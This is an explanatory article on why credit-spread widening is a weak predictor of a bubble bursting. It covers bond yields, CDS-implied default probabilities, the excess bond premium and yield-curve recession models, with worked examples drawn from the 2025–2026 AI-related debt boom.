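# Why it is hard to forecast whether a bubble will burst: bond-market stress, raised risk and predicted collapse

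## What are a bubble, a credit spread and a correction?

A financial bubble is a rise in the price of an asset, such as a company's shares or a city's houses, well beyond what the asset's future earnings justify. It continues because buyers expect further rises. Companies in the middle of a boom often borrow to expand, and many of them do so by selling bonds. The extra yearly return that investors want for lending to a company instead of a government is the company's credit spread. When spreads rise across a booming industry, commentators often reason in four steps:

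1. Credit spreads on the industry's debt have widened.
2. So lenders expect trouble.
3. So the risk of a crash in the industry's shares has risen.
4. So the bubble will burst.

The conclusion may be right in a given case, but each step needs its own evidence. Market prices show whether spreads have widened. It is harder to infer what lenders expect from this, because spreads also move for reasons that have little to do with fear of default. Showing that shares are more likely to crash when lenders are worried requires a historical record that includes the times when spreads widened and no crash followed. The risk of a crash can also rise a great deal while a crash remains unlikely, so evidence that a crash has become more likely does not show that it will happen.

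### Bubbles

Economists usually define a bubble by comparing an asset's price with its fundamental value, meaning the value today of everything investors can expect the asset to pay over its lifetime. Later payments count for less, because money in hand today can earn interest. If a share will pay dividends of d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on in the coming years, and investors want a return of r a year, its fundamental value is

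d₁/(1 + r) + d₂/(1 + r)² + d₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Suppose the dividend is $5 a year forever and r is 5%. The sum is then $100, so if the share trades at $160, the other $60 is the bubble. But if the dividend will grow by 2% a year, the sum is about $167, and the same share at $160 is slightly cheap. Brunnermeier (2008), in *Bubbles*, adds that an overpriced asset stays overpriced because its owners believe they can sell it for even more.

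As the example suggests, a modest disagreement about growth can determine whether there is a bubble. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, says that fundamental value is often difficult and sometimes impossible to work out. One could wait and add up the payments that actually arrive, but *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (Baumann and Janischewski, 2025) puts that wait at about 30 years.

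This definition doesn't require a collapse. Baumann and Janischewski surveyed 122 papers on bubbles and found a definition in 110 of them. Of those, 92 used fundamental value in some form, and only 11 included a crash in the definition. Popular usage is closer to that of the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who in 1978 described a bubble as a rapid and unsustainable rise that eventually implodes. The Chicago article objects that Kindleberger's description assumes an explanation for the rise and fall. Prices might have risen because one event raised demand for the asset and fallen because a later, unrelated event lowered it.

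Eugene Fama's Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), defined a bubble more strictly, as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Fama was describing what people who want regulators to act against bubbles seem to mean by the word, and he doubted that anyone could reliably identify one. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) later tested that doubt in *Bubbles for Fama*. On this definition, anyone who calls a boom a bubble has already forecast its collapse, and that forecast follows from the definition rather than from bond prices.

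*Speculative Asset Prices* (Shiller, 2014) describes a bubble as a kind of social epidemic, in which news of rising prices draws in more investors. A sudden, final burst is not essential to this definition. The American stock booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 all inflated again within a few years. Because definitions differ, people who agree that an industry is in a bubble can still disagree about what its share prices will do next.

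### Bonds, yields and spreads

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower promises to make fixed interest payments, called coupons, and to repay the bond's face value on a set date. The price at which investors trade the bond, however, changes from day to day. The bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys at today's price and holds the bond until the repayment date, provided that the borrower pays in full.

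A bond's price and yield move in opposite directions because its payments are fixed. *Interest rate risk*, a 2013 investor bulletin from the US securities regulator, the SEC, gives the example of a ten-year government bond that costs $1,000 and pays 3%, or $30 a year. A year later the market rate has risen to 4%. New $1,000 bonds now pay $40 a year, so nobody will pay $1,000 for the old one, and its price falls to $925. A buyer at that price earns a yield of 4%, which comes from the $30 a year and the $75 gain when the government repays the full $1,000.

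A company's bond with exactly the same payments sells for less because the company might fail. If investors pay $856 for it, its yield is 5%. The credit spread is the difference between the two bonds' yields, here one percentage point, or 100 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). If investors become more worried about the company and its bond drops to $794, the yield rises to 6% and the spread doubles to 200 basis points.

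But the company's bond could also fall to $794 without anyone changing their opinion of the company, if the government yield rose from 4% to 5% and the spread stayed at 100 basis points. New borrowing would cost the company about 6% in both cases. A headline about "soaring borrowing costs" therefore doesn't show whether lenders have become more nervous about the borrower. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* noted in the summer of 2026 that rising government yields would have pushed up borrowing costs for the companies behind the AI boom even if investors had had no worries about them.

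Investors can also trade the risk of default separately, through a credit default swap (CDS). The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points of the debt insured. According to Axios, five-year CDS on Oracle, a technology company that was raising money for data centres, had reached a record 212 basis points. At that price, insuring $10 million of Oracle's bonds cost about $212,000 a year. The record means only that the price was higher than Oracle's earlier ones, and Axios still described credit worries about the big technology companies as relatively small.

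### Why lenders and shareholders can disagree

Lenders and shareholders have different claims on the same company. Campbell and Taksler (2003) explain in *Equity Volatility and Corporate Bond Yields* that shareholders receive all the profit left after the company has paid its debts, while bondholders, who have lent it money, never receive more than the promised payments. A shareholder's possible gain therefore has no fixed limit, and the most a shareholder can lose is the price of the shares.

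Suppose a company owes $100 million, due in a year, and its business will certainly be worth $120 million by then. Lenders will get $100 million and shareholders $20 million. The managers then swap this safe business for a gamble with even odds of being worth $180 million or $60 million, which still averages $120 million. Lenders now get either $100 million or $60 million, an average of $80 million. Shareholders get either $80 million or nothing, an average of $40 million. When investors learn of the swap, the price of the bonds should fall and the price of the shares should rise, without either group of investors having made a mistake.

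Something like this may have happened in the late 1990s, when American share prices rose strongly while corporate bonds did badly. In Campbell and Taksler's sample of bonds from fairly safe companies, the average spread fell from 101 basis points in 1995 to 75 in 1996, then rose to 133 in 1999. Higher expected profits make default less likely and should narrow spreads, so optimism about profits cannot explain the later rise. Campbell and Taksler point to the growing volatility of individual companies' shares. Differences in volatility accounted for about a third of the variation in spreads, as much as credit ratings did. Campbell and Taksler also considered other possible causes, including a greater willingness to pay for government bonds because these are easy to sell.

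A widening spread can mean that a company has become riskier without meaning that its shares are overpriced. A company with very little debt can lose 80% of its share price and still repay every lender in full, so a narrow spread is poor evidence that its shares are sensibly priced.

### Corrections, crashes, recessions and financial crises

People use "burst" for events of very different sizes. A correction is a fall in prices of at least 10% from a recent peak. A crash is a fall of at least 40% from a peak within two years, the threshold that Greenwood and colleagues use for industries. Both terms describe only market prices.

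The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private body whose dates for American recessions most economists accept, defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. Its *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* rejects the common rule of thumb that two consecutive quarters of falling output make a recession. In a financial crisis, a country's banks lose much of their ability to lend because of heavy losses, failures or runs.

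A crash can lead to a recession, usually, according to the Chicago article, because banks and other lenders have bought the overpriced asset or lent to people who did. When the price falls, they take large losses and cut back on credit, and then households and companies that had no part in the boom have to spend less. But this sequence can stop partway, as it did in the United States after 2000. An index of internet shares crashed by more than 75% between March 2000 and the end of that year, according to Brunnermeier. The recession that followed, from March to November 2001, was mild, without two consecutive quarters of falling output. The NBER did not announce that it had begun until 26 November 2001, the month in which it ended.

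The 2001 recession did not bring a banking crisis. Schuermann's 2004 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *Why Were Banks Better Off in the 2001 Recession?*, found that bank profits were among the highest in thirty years. The San Francisco Fed's *The Current Strength of the U.S. Banking Sector* reports that bank shares beat the wider market during the recession. Companies could also still borrow. They sold 26.1% more new bonds in the first nine months of 2001 than in the same months of 2000, according to *Business Credit in 2001* by the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits.

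Banks did lose money on some loans. Schuermann reports that they wrote off 8.84% of their credit card lending in early 2002, compared with 3.56% at the start of the 1990–91 recession. But they had been charging risky customers more, and had passed some of their risk to insurers and fund managers through credit derivatives, which include CDS. Schuermann says luck also helped, since short-term interest rates fell quickly and the recession was shallow. The outcome might have been worse if banks had lent heavily against internet shares. When companies finance a boom with debt, lenders can bear more of the eventual losses, and the same fall in share prices can do more harm.

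### Three kinds of claim

People who discuss a boom may be measuring the present, saying that a probability has changed, or predicting an outcome by a certain date. "Spreads have doubled since June" is a measurement that can be checked against price records. "A crash is more likely than it was in June" is a claim about probability, and no single outcome can refute it. If the chance of a crash within a year rises from 5% to 15%, the risk has tripled, but there is still an 85% chance of no crash. "The industry's shares will fall at least 40% from their peak by the end of 2027" is a prediction that can be checked in January 2028. The argument from spreads to a burst starts with a measurement and ends with what sounds like a prediction but has no date, so its defenders can always say that the crash is still coming.

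The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, has made both measurements and judgements of probability about the same markets. In July 2026 it measured a significant increase since December in share-market leverage, meaning investment with borrowed money, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). A few months earlier, it had judged that the economic damage from conflict in the Middle East made several weaknesses in the financial system more likely to turn into trouble, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

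Claims about probability tend to sound more certain when other people repeat them. In October 2025 the committee said that the risk of a "sharp market correction" had increased, partly because shares in AI companies looked expensive. Axios' *This central bank says what the Federal Reserve won't* (2025) quotes the committee as saying that a sudden correction "could occur" if any of the risks it had identified came to pass. Elizabeth Greenberg's *Bank of England Warns of “Sharp Market Correction”* reported the statement under a headline that also called the AI bubble "Ready to Burst", and the trade publication Computing ran the headline *AI bubble heading for ‘market correction’ warns Bank of England*. Credit spreads had narrowed since June, as Bloomberg Government's *BOE Says Soaring AI Valuations Risk Sharp Market Correction* (2025) noted, and rising spreads were not part of the committee's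 warning.

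## What does stress in the bond market measure?

Stress in the bond market can mean wider spreads or falls in the price of government bonds. Lenders charge for several things when they set a spread, including the losses they expect from defaults. The argument that wider spreads predict a burst bubble assumes that lenders expect trouble, but spreads can also widen for other reasons.

### The parts of a credit spread

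As a rough approximation,

credit spread ≈ expected loss from default + reward for bearing risk + compensation for poor liquidity + effect of new supply

Expected loss is the easiest part to calculate. Suppose a company wants to borrow $100 for a year when the government pays 4%. Lenders see a 2% chance that the company will default, and think they would then recover 40% of what it owes. A lender who cares only about the average result will ask for a repayment X that matches the government's $104:

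0.98 × X + 0.02 × 0.4 × X = $104

This gives X = $105.26, so the spread is 126 basis points. A common shortcut is to multiply the chance of default by the share of the debt that lenders would lose. Here it gives 2% × 60%, or 120 basis points.

Most lenders want more than this because defaults come in clusters. Of the companies rated by the credit rating agency S&P, 0.37% defaulted in 2007 and 4.15% in 2009, according to S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025). Lending to hundreds of companies protects a lender against the failure of any one of them, but it doesn't help much in a year when many fail together. The lender's shares and property have probably lost value in such a year too. The extra amount that lenders charge for this is called the reward for bearing risk.

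Liquidity is how easily an investor can sell a bond. Government bonds are very easy to sell, while many corporate bonds trade rarely, and a dealer will buy them only at a discount. If selling a bond costs 1% of its value and its typical owner sells after two years, the owner needs about 50 basis points of extra yield a year to cover that cost. When dealers become reluctant to hold bonds, the cost rises and spreads widen, even if nobody thinks the borrowers are more likely to default.

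New supply can also widen spreads. Axios reported in summer 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted $489 billion of AI-related bonds and loans in the first part of the year, compared with an estimated $322 billion in all of 2025. Many funds limit how much they lend to one company or industry. Once the most eager buyers reach their limits, borrowers have to offer higher yields to attract others, and existing bonds fall in price to match. The JPMorgan analyst Erica Spear expected new bond issues and worries about an AI bubble to widen spreads in 2026, according to Axios' *How to monitor tech debt that could fuel an AI bubble*. The effect of new supply is hard to separate from that of expected loss, because a company that sells more bonds also has more debt to repay.

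A bond's price doesn't show how much each of these parts contributes to its spread, and a single company's bonds can have different spreads. On 20 July 2026, the spread was about 205 basis points on an Oracle bond due in 2036 and about 263 on one due in 2056, according to 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news agency. Both bonds depend on the same company, but the second exposes lenders for twenty more years. A change in "Oracle's spread" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which bond it refers to.

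### Hedging and the price of default insurance

CDS prices and bond spreads should stay fairly close to each other. An investor who owns a company's bond and a CDS on it has something like a government bond, since the CDS covers the loss if the company defaults. If the bond's spread were 200 basis points and the CDS cost 150, the investor could keep the other 50 while taking very little risk. Investors would buy both, which would narrow the spread and raise the CDS price. But this trade ties up money and isn't perfectly safe, so a gap can last, and heavy demand for CDS can raise their price.

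Such demand may come from investors who want to lend more. Suppose a bank is allowed to have at most $500 million at risk with any one company. If it buys CDS on $200 million of the company's debt, it may be able to lend $700 million. The bank has no new reason to expect a default, but the CDS seller now has more to lose and may charge more for the next one.

The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios in late 2025 that investors in technology companies were hedging with CDS so that they could buy more bonds. CDS trading had grown by 90% since early September. Oracle's latest bond sale gave his view some support, because investors ordered five times as many bonds as were on offer. But Oracle's spreads had widened by about 30 basis points after its latest results. Strong demand at a higher yield shows that investors are still willing to lend, but it doesn't show that they are as comfortable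 with the risk as before.

Later reports described the buyers' motives differently. DiMauro (2026), in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, wrote that investors were buying CDS to protect themselves against defaults by heavily indebted companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading* linked the rise in trading that October to fears that the AI boom might reverse. Which account is right can't be determined from trading volumes, because every purchase is also a sale, and a bank hedging a new loan buys the same contract as a speculator who expects a default.

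Prices are somewhat more informative. Kedrosky suggested watching for CDS prices far above the levels that hedging could explain, and for buyers who had no bonds to protect. It also helps to check whether bonds are moving. On 20 July 2026, when Oracle's five-year CDS rose from about 198 to as much as 203 basis points, the spreads on the two bonds above widened by 8 or 9 basis points, according to 财联社. Hedging alone would more naturally have raised the CDS price without widening the bond spreads as much. This is only weak evidence of something beyond hedging, because sellers of CDS often protect themselves by betting against the company's bonds, which widens the bond spreads too.

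### From a CDS price to a chance of default

Traders often convert a CDS price into a probability of default. Let s be the yearly fee for each dollar of debt insured, R the share of the debt that lenders would recover, and λ the default intensity, which is the yearly rate of default for a company that has not defaulted yet. While the company survives, the seller collects s a year. The seller also faces an average loss of λ × (1 − R) a year, so the contract breaks even when

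s = λ × (1 − R), or λ = s/(1 − R)

At the 212 basis points that Axios reported for Oracle in the summer of 2026, and with the usual assumption that lenders recover 40%,

λ = 0.0212/0.6 = 0.035, or about 3.5% a year

If λ stays the same, the company's chance of surviving for five years is e^(−5λ), or about 84%, so the implied chance of default is about 16%. This is a little less than five times 3.5% because a company can default only once.

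The implied chance of default depends a good deal on how much lenders are assumed to recover. The same fee implies a 12% chance of default if lenders would recover 20% of their money, and 23% if they would recover 60%. When recovery is higher, the seller pays out less on each default, so the same fee implies a higher chance of default. Oracle's five-year CDS price has also risen a long way since that summer, reaching 384.87 basis points on 4 December 2026, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters report. With 40% recovery, that implies about a 27% chance of default over five years.

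These figures are far above the historical default rates of companies with similar credit ratings. In July 2026, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest grade above junk. Between 1981 and 2024, an average of 2.40% of companies with that rating defaulted within five years, according to S&P Global. The 16% implied by the summer's CDS price is nearly seven times as high, and closer to the 14.69% for companies rated B, five steps lower.

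The calculation also works in reverse. A 2.40% chance of default over five years is about 0.49% a year. With 40% recovery, a seller would need a fee of 29 basis points to break even, which leaves about 183 of the 212 basis points unexplained.

Some of the difference may come from the comparison itself. Oracle had just lost a higher rating and was still borrowing heavily, so it may have been riskier than the average BBB- company. But according to 财联社, Moody's still rated Oracle Baa2, which corresponds to BBB on S&P's scale. Only 1.09% of companies rated BBB defaulted within five years, less than half the rate for BBB-. S&P's default figures also include distressed exchanges, in which lenders accept worse terms because the borrower is in trouble. These made up 59.3% of the defaults it recorded in 2024. A CDS contract may define default more narrowly, in which case a fair comparison would use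 a lower historical rate and the gap would be larger.

### Why the probability in a price is usually too high

The 16% is a risk-neutral probability. It would be the real chance of default if investors wanted no reward for bearing risk and nothing else affected the price. Investors do want a reward, so the risk-neutral probability of default is usually higher than the real one.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a recession next year. A company has a 10% chance of defaulting if the recession comes and no chance otherwise, so its real chance of default is 1%. A CDS that pays $60 on default will pay 60 cents on average. But investors value money more in a recession, when their other investments have fallen and some of them have lost their jobs. If a dollar is worth three times as much to them then, they will price the contract as though the chance of a recession were

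(0.1 × 3)/(0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 25%

The risk-neutral chance of default is then 25% × 10%, or 2.5%, and the fee is $1.50 (leaving out interest). Everyone in this example knows the real chance is 1%. Now suppose investors suffer losses elsewhere and come to value a dollar in a recession at five times its usual worth. The fee rises to $2.14 and the risk-neutral chance to about 3.6%. Someone who took that number for a forecast would think the company had become much more likely to fail, although the real chance was still 1%.

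For safer companies the gap can be very large. Hull, Predescu and White, in *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums*, found that the default probability implied by the prices of seven-year A-rated bonds was on average almost ten times the historical one. Oracle's ratio of about seven is therefore not in itself a sign of panic.

Investors can also lose money on a bond without a default. According to S&P Global, an average of 0.21% of companies rated BBB- defaulted within a year, but nearly 9% had a junk rating by the end of it. Some funds can't hold junk bonds and may have to sell them at a bad price. A holder who fears this will pay more for a CDS, since its value tends to rise when the company's credit worsens. The formula attributes the whole fee to expected default, including the part that holders pay because they fear a forced sale.

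Oracle's real chance of default was probably between 2.40% and 16%, but the CDS price can't show where. Neither figure is a good estimate, because the historical rate leaves out what investors know about Oracle, while the rate from the CDS price includes the reward for risk and the effects of hedging and liquidity.

### The excess bond premium

For the bond market as a whole, economists can remove much of the default risk from spreads. Gilchrist and Zakrajšek (2012), in *Credit Spreads and Business Cycle Fluctuations*, call the remainder the excess bond premium. Spreads help to predict how the economy will do, and Gilchrist explains in *The Role of Financial Factors in Economic Fluctuations* that the two wanted to know why. Wider spreads might mean that borrowers have become riskier, or that bondholders have become less willing to bear the same risk.

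Favara, Gilchrist and colleagues (2016), in *Recession Risk and the Excess Bond Premium*, set out the calculation. It starts with bonds from a large sample of American companies outside finance. For each bond, the economists construct an imaginary risk-free bond with exactly the same payments on the same dates, and subtract its yield from the real bond's yield. An ordinary government bond would be a worse match, because even if its final repayment fell on the same day, its coupons might return the investor's money faster or more slowly. Call the result Sᵢₜ[k], the spread in month t on bond k of company i. The average spread over all Nₜ bonds in that month is

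Sₜ = (1/Nₜ) × Σᵢ Σₖ Sᵢₜ[k]

The next step is a regression, a statistical method for finding how one quantity typically varies with others:

ln Sᵢₜ[k] = β × DFTᵢₜ + γ′Zᵢₜ[k] + εᵢₜ[k]

DFT is the company's risk of default, which Gilchrist and Zakrajšek measured using the "distance to default". This compares the gap between a company's assets and its debts with how much the value of those assets tends to move. As a simplified example, a company with assets of $150 million, debts of $100 million and typical yearly swings of $30 million is about 1.7 swings from default. Z stands for the bond's other features, including its credit rating, and γ′Z is a weighted sum of them. The economists also allowed for many companies' right to repay a bond early. The last term, ε, is the part of the log spread that the other terms don't explain.

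The regression gives a predicted spread for each bond:

Ŝᵢₜ[k] = exp(β̂ × DFTᵢₜ + γ̂′Zᵢₜ[k] + σ̂²/2)

The hats mark estimates, and σ̂² is the estimated variance of ε. The regression predicts the logarithm of the spread, and converting an average logarithm straight back into basis points gives too low an average. The term σ̂²/2 corrects for this. If σ̂ were 0.4, the correction would raise the predicted spreads by about 8%.

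Averaging the predicted spreads in the same way gives Ŝₜ, and the excess bond premium is the difference:

EBPₜ = Sₜ − Ŝₜ

Suppose the market had only two bonds, with spreads of 150 and 350 basis points and predicted spreads of 140 and 290. The averages are 250 and 215, so the premium is 35. Next month the second company becomes more likely to default, and its spread rises to 450 and its predicted spread to 390. The average spread is now 300, but the premium is still 35, because that added risk accounts for the whole rise. If instead both spreads had risen by 50 with no change in either company's risk, the average would also have been 300, but the premium would have risen to 85.

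When the excess bond premium is zero, investors are still charging their usual reward for bearing default risk. The predicted spreads include that reward because the regression is fitted to spreads that investors have actually charged. A BBB- bond might have a predicted spread of 150 basis points even though its expected loss, from S&P's averages, is only about 29. The premium measures how much more or less than usual investors are charging for such a bond, so it can be negative.

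The premium is also a residual, so it contains whatever the regression fails to capture. The measures of credit risk account for about 70% of the variation in spreads between bonds, according to Favara and colleagues. The premium can also reflect poor liquidity, heavy supply and default risk that the distance to default misses. Missed default risk could matter in a bubble because economists calculate the distance to default partly from share prices. Overpriced shares make companies look safer than they are and lower their predicted spreads. If lenders are less optimistic than shareholders and keep charging the same, the premium rises. Lenders would then seem to have lost their appetite for risk, when they had only disagreed with shareholders about how much risk there was.

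Gilchrist and Zakrajšek think a rise in the premium reflects a fall in the financial sector's capacity to bear risk. Banks and funds that have lost money lend less, and the economy suffers. Favara and colleagues say that investors may also overreact to news. After several good years they become complacent and lend cheaply to weak companies, then become too pessimistic after a run of bad news. In either case the premium can change when companies' prospects haven't, which is part of why economists have tested it as a warning of recession.

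The premium is an average over many bonds, so it is a poor guide to trouble at one company. If a company had issued 20 of the 1,000 bonds in a sample and their spreads all rose by 200 basis points, the average spread would rise by only 4 basis points. The average is also unweighted, so a very large bond counts no more than a small one, and the premium could barely move even if a few heavily indebted companies were in serious difficulty.

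### Three things that people call stress

News reports can use "bond-market stress" to mean higher government yields, wider spreads across the market, or wider spreads on a few borrowers' bonds. These can happen together, but they have different causes.

A long-term government yield has two parts:

ten-year yield ≈ average short-term rate that investors expect over ten years + term premium

Part of a ten-year bond's yield reflects the short-term rates that investors expect over those ten years. The central bank largely controls short-term rates, so this part depends on what investors think it will do. They may expect higher rates because they expect more inflation or because the economy is growing quickly. The other part, the term premium, is the extra return that investors want for locking in a yield for ten years instead of making a series of short loans. It may rise if inflation becomes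 harder to predict or if the government has to sell a lot of bonds.

The term premium is easy to confuse with the term spread, which Favara and colleagues define as the ten-year minus the three-month government yield. Suppose the three-month yield is 4.25%, investors expect short-term rates to average 3.75% over the next decade, and the ten-year yield is 4.5%. The term premium is then 0.75 percentage points and the term spread is 0.25. The term spread is smaller because investors expect the central bank to cut rates. Both measures concern only government debt, so neither is a credit spread.

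When spreads widen across the market, investors may expect more defaults everywhere, or may want more reward for the same risk. The excess bond premium helps to distinguish between these two explanations. If spreads widen only for a few borrowers, the cause is more likely to be specific to those companies, such as weaker profits, a large bond sale or heavy hedging. Comparing them with similar companies can help to identify it. In the summer of 2026, Axios reported that CDS prices had risen slightly even for technology companies with better credit than Oracle, but that Apple, which was not spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, had the lowest CDS price among its large rivals. That suggests investors were worried mainly about AI spending and the borrowing behind it, and less about technology companies in general.

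Stress can also show up in quantities. A company that doesn't like the yield investors demand may cancel its bond sale. If few of its older bonds trade that week, their quoted spreads may hardly move, even though the company failed to borrow the money it wanted.

### What each kind of stress means for share prices

Government yields affect share prices through the discount rate, the yearly return r that investors require when they value future earnings. It is roughly a government yield plus a reward for the risk of owning shares. If the government yield rises and nothing else changes, r rises too, and each dollar of future earnings is worth less today. The effect is much larger for distant earnings:

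| When the company earns $100 | Value today at 8% | Value today at 9% | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In 1 year | $92.59 | $91.74 | −0.9% |
| In 5 years | $68.06 | $64.99 | −4.5% |
| In 10 years | $46.32 | $42.24 | −8.8% |
| In 20 years | $21.45 | $17.84 | −16.8% |
| In 30 years | $9.94 | $7.54 | −24.2% |

Companies in a boom often have small profits now and hope for large ones later, so higher yields tend to reduce their value most. If a share's next yearly dividend is d, its dividends grow at a rate g forever, and the discount rate is r, its fundamental value is d/(r − g). With growth of 5%, raising r from 8% to 9% reduces the value from about 33 times the next dividend to 25 times, a fall of 25%. With growth of 2%, the same rise in r reduces the value by only 14%.

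A fall of 25% would be a correction, but not a crash by the 40% threshold. It could happen without a bubble, because the fundamental value itself would have fallen. For the faster-growing company to lose 40% of its value, r would have to rise by two percentage points, to 10%, and investors would have to expect it to stay there. If r were one point higher for five years and then went back to 8%, the value of earnings after those five years would fall by only 4.5%.

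A rise in government yields is not enough to tell whether shares ought to fall, because the reason for the rise also matters. If yields rise by a point because investors expect faster growth, and the company's own expected growth also rises by a point, r − g stays the same and so does the value of the share. The same is true of inflation if the company can raise its prices and profits in line with it. A rise in the term premium is more clearly bad for shares because it brings no extra earnings.

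Wider spreads across the market can reduce both expected earnings and the value investors put on them. Investors who want more reward for holding corporate bonds will often want more for holding shares too, which raises r. Companies also have to pay more on new borrowing, although their total interest bill rises gradually because old bonds keep their fixed coupons. A company with $50 billion of debt that has to replace $10 billion of it this year will pay an extra $100 million a year if its spread has risen by one percentage point. The damage is greater if lenders refuse new loans and companies cut investment and jobs. Gilchrist and Zakrajšek found that when the excess bond premium rose for reasons unrelated to the current state of the economy, economic activity and asset prices fell. This supports the view that market-wide stress is bad for shares on average, but it is much weaker evidence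 about whether a particular industry will crash.

When spreads widen for only a few borrowers, their shares may not have fallen. A riskier strategy can hurt a company's lenders while helping its shareholders, and hedging or new bond supply can widen a spread without any change in the company's prospects.

The effect on the rest of the industry depends on how much of its spending these borrowers pay for. Suppose a company plans to build a data centre that will return 7% a year. It will probably go ahead if it can borrow at 6%, and drop the plan if it has to pay 8%. Its suppliers then lose an order, and their shares may fall even if they have no debt. But a richer competitor that can still borrow at 5% might build the data centre instead, and the suppliers would lose little. If the competitor is already building as fast as it can get chips and electricity, it can't take on the extra project,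 and more expensive credit for a few weak companies could slow the whole boom.

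## How often have bond-market warnings of recession come true?

Economists have tested bond-market warnings mainly against recessions. The NBER dates American recessions by month, so it is easy to check whether a warning was right. A signal that predicts recessions may still predict share-price crashes poorly. But the record on recessions is long, and it covers two different warnings: a high excess bond premium and an inverted yield curve, in which short-term government debt yields more than long-term government debt.

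### The excess bond premium

Favara and colleagues used American data for the 519 months from January 1973 to March 2016. For each month they recorded whether the economy was in recession at any point from then until twelve months later. They compared this with the excess bond premium (EBP), the part of the average credit spread that companies' default risk doesn't explain. The simplest version of their model is

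P(recession within 12 months) = Φ(a + b × EBPₜ)

This is called a probit model. The function Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and a and b are the values that best fit the past data. Because Φ is S-shaped, a given rise in the premium changes the probability most when the probability is near 50%.

Favara and colleagues first estimated the chance of recession using the whole credit spread, the term spread and the Federal Reserve's interest rate after inflation. A rise of 50 basis points in the credit spread added about 7 percentage points to the chance of recession. They then split the credit spread into the excess bond premium and the part that reflects expected defaults. A 50-point rise in the excess bond premium added 15 percentage points, but a rise in the expected-default part had no statistically significant effect.

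The part of the spread that best measures expected defaults gave no useful warning of recession. The useful warning came from changes in how much investors charged for a given risk, together with anything the calculation left out. This counts against the argument that wider spreads are a warning because lenders expect trouble.

In the summer of 2015 investors began to worry about global growth, especially about China. By February 2016 the premium was as high as it had been in the early summer of 2008. The model then gave a 55% chance of a recession at some point between March 2016 and February 2017, compared with a base rate of about 30%, but no recession came. The premium had fallen in March, before Favara and colleagues published their note on 8 April.

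The note also describes an earlier false alarm. In 2002 accounting scandals bankrupted several large companies, and both spreads and the premium rose sharply, but the economy did not go back into recession.

There are two reasons to discount the model's record of only a few false alarms in four decades. First, Favara and colleagues fitted a and b to the same months that the model then appeared to predict, and those months contained only six recessions. Second, the record counts the model as correct even when a recession had already started. By the NBER's dates, about half of the months that make up the 30% base rate were themselves recession months. Someone who knew in February 2016 that the economy was still growing should therefore have put the chance of recession somewhat below 55%.

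The base rate is also lower for an economy that is still growing. *Monetary Policy, Inflation Outlook, and Recession Probabilities* (2022), an article from the Chicago Fed, puts the chance of entering a recession within a year at 15.5%, using data from 1962 to 2022. Even that may now be too high, because recessions have become less frequent. The economist Scott Sumner, in the newsletter *The Pursuit of Happiness*, counts 19 American recessions in the first 83 years of the twentieth century and only four since 1983, a fall from about 23% a year to about 9%.

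Past values of the premium also change. Favara, Gilchrist and colleagues (2016), in *Updating the Recession Risk and the Excess Bond Premium*, warned that the whole series may change each month, because companies correct their old accounts and the sample of bonds changes as companies repay some and issue others. Companies also publish balance sheets only quarterly, so for the latest months the economists combine new bond and share prices with old accounts. The revisions are usually modest but are largest for the most recent months, which are the ones a forecaster needs. A fair check of an old warning uses the figures available at the time.

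### What one miss can show

Even if the model's 55% chance of recession was exactly right, the year after February 2016 had a 45% chance of passing without one, as it did.

The miss is still weak evidence against the model. Suppose someone trusted the model's 55% chance of recession and the base rate of 30% equally. The chance of no recession was 45% under the model and 70% under the base rate, so that person's trust in the model should fall from 50% to 45/(45 + 70), or about 39%.

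Properly testing a model's recession probabilities requires many separate forecasts. If a reliable model gave a 55% chance of recession on 20 separate occasions, recessions should follow about 11 of them, and anything from 7 to 15 would be unsurprising. But the United States has had only twelve recessions since the Second World War, according to *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025), an article on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. Using monthly forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because the periods they cover overlap. The twelve months after January and the twelve months after February share eleven months.

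### The yield curve

Ten-year government bonds usually yield more than three-month government debt. The yield curve inverts when investors expect short-term rates to fall far enough. Suppose the three-month yield is 5%, and investors expect short-term rates to average 5% over the next year and 3% over the following nine. Their expected average over the ten years is then 3.2%. If the term premium is half a percentage point, the ten-year yield is 3.7% and the term spread is −1.3 percentage points.

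Central banks usually cut rates in a recession, so investors who fear one expect lower rates. Engstrom and Sharpe (2022), in *(Don't Fear) The Yield Curve, Reprise*, describe this as "reverse causality", in which the curve inverts because investors are already pessimistic about the economy. If so, an inversion reflects investors' views and is not an independent sign of trouble.

An inversion might also do some economic damage itself. *Why the Treasury yield curve is important* (Phillips, 2026) explains that banks borrow for short periods and lend for longer ones, so an inverted curve gives them less reason to lend. The evidence is mixed. Engstrom and Sharpe cite research finding that a steeper curve raised banks' interest margins, but that the effect faded after about two years.

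The New York Fed publishes a recession probability based on the term spread. With the parameters given in the New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026), the formula is

P(recession twelve months from now) = Φ(−0.5333 − 0.6330 × term spread)

This gives the following probabilities:

| Term spread, in percentage points | Chance of recession a year later |
|---:|---:|
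| 2.00 | 4% |
| 1.00 | 12% |
| 0.00 | 30% |
| −1.00 | 54% |
| −1.71 | 71% |

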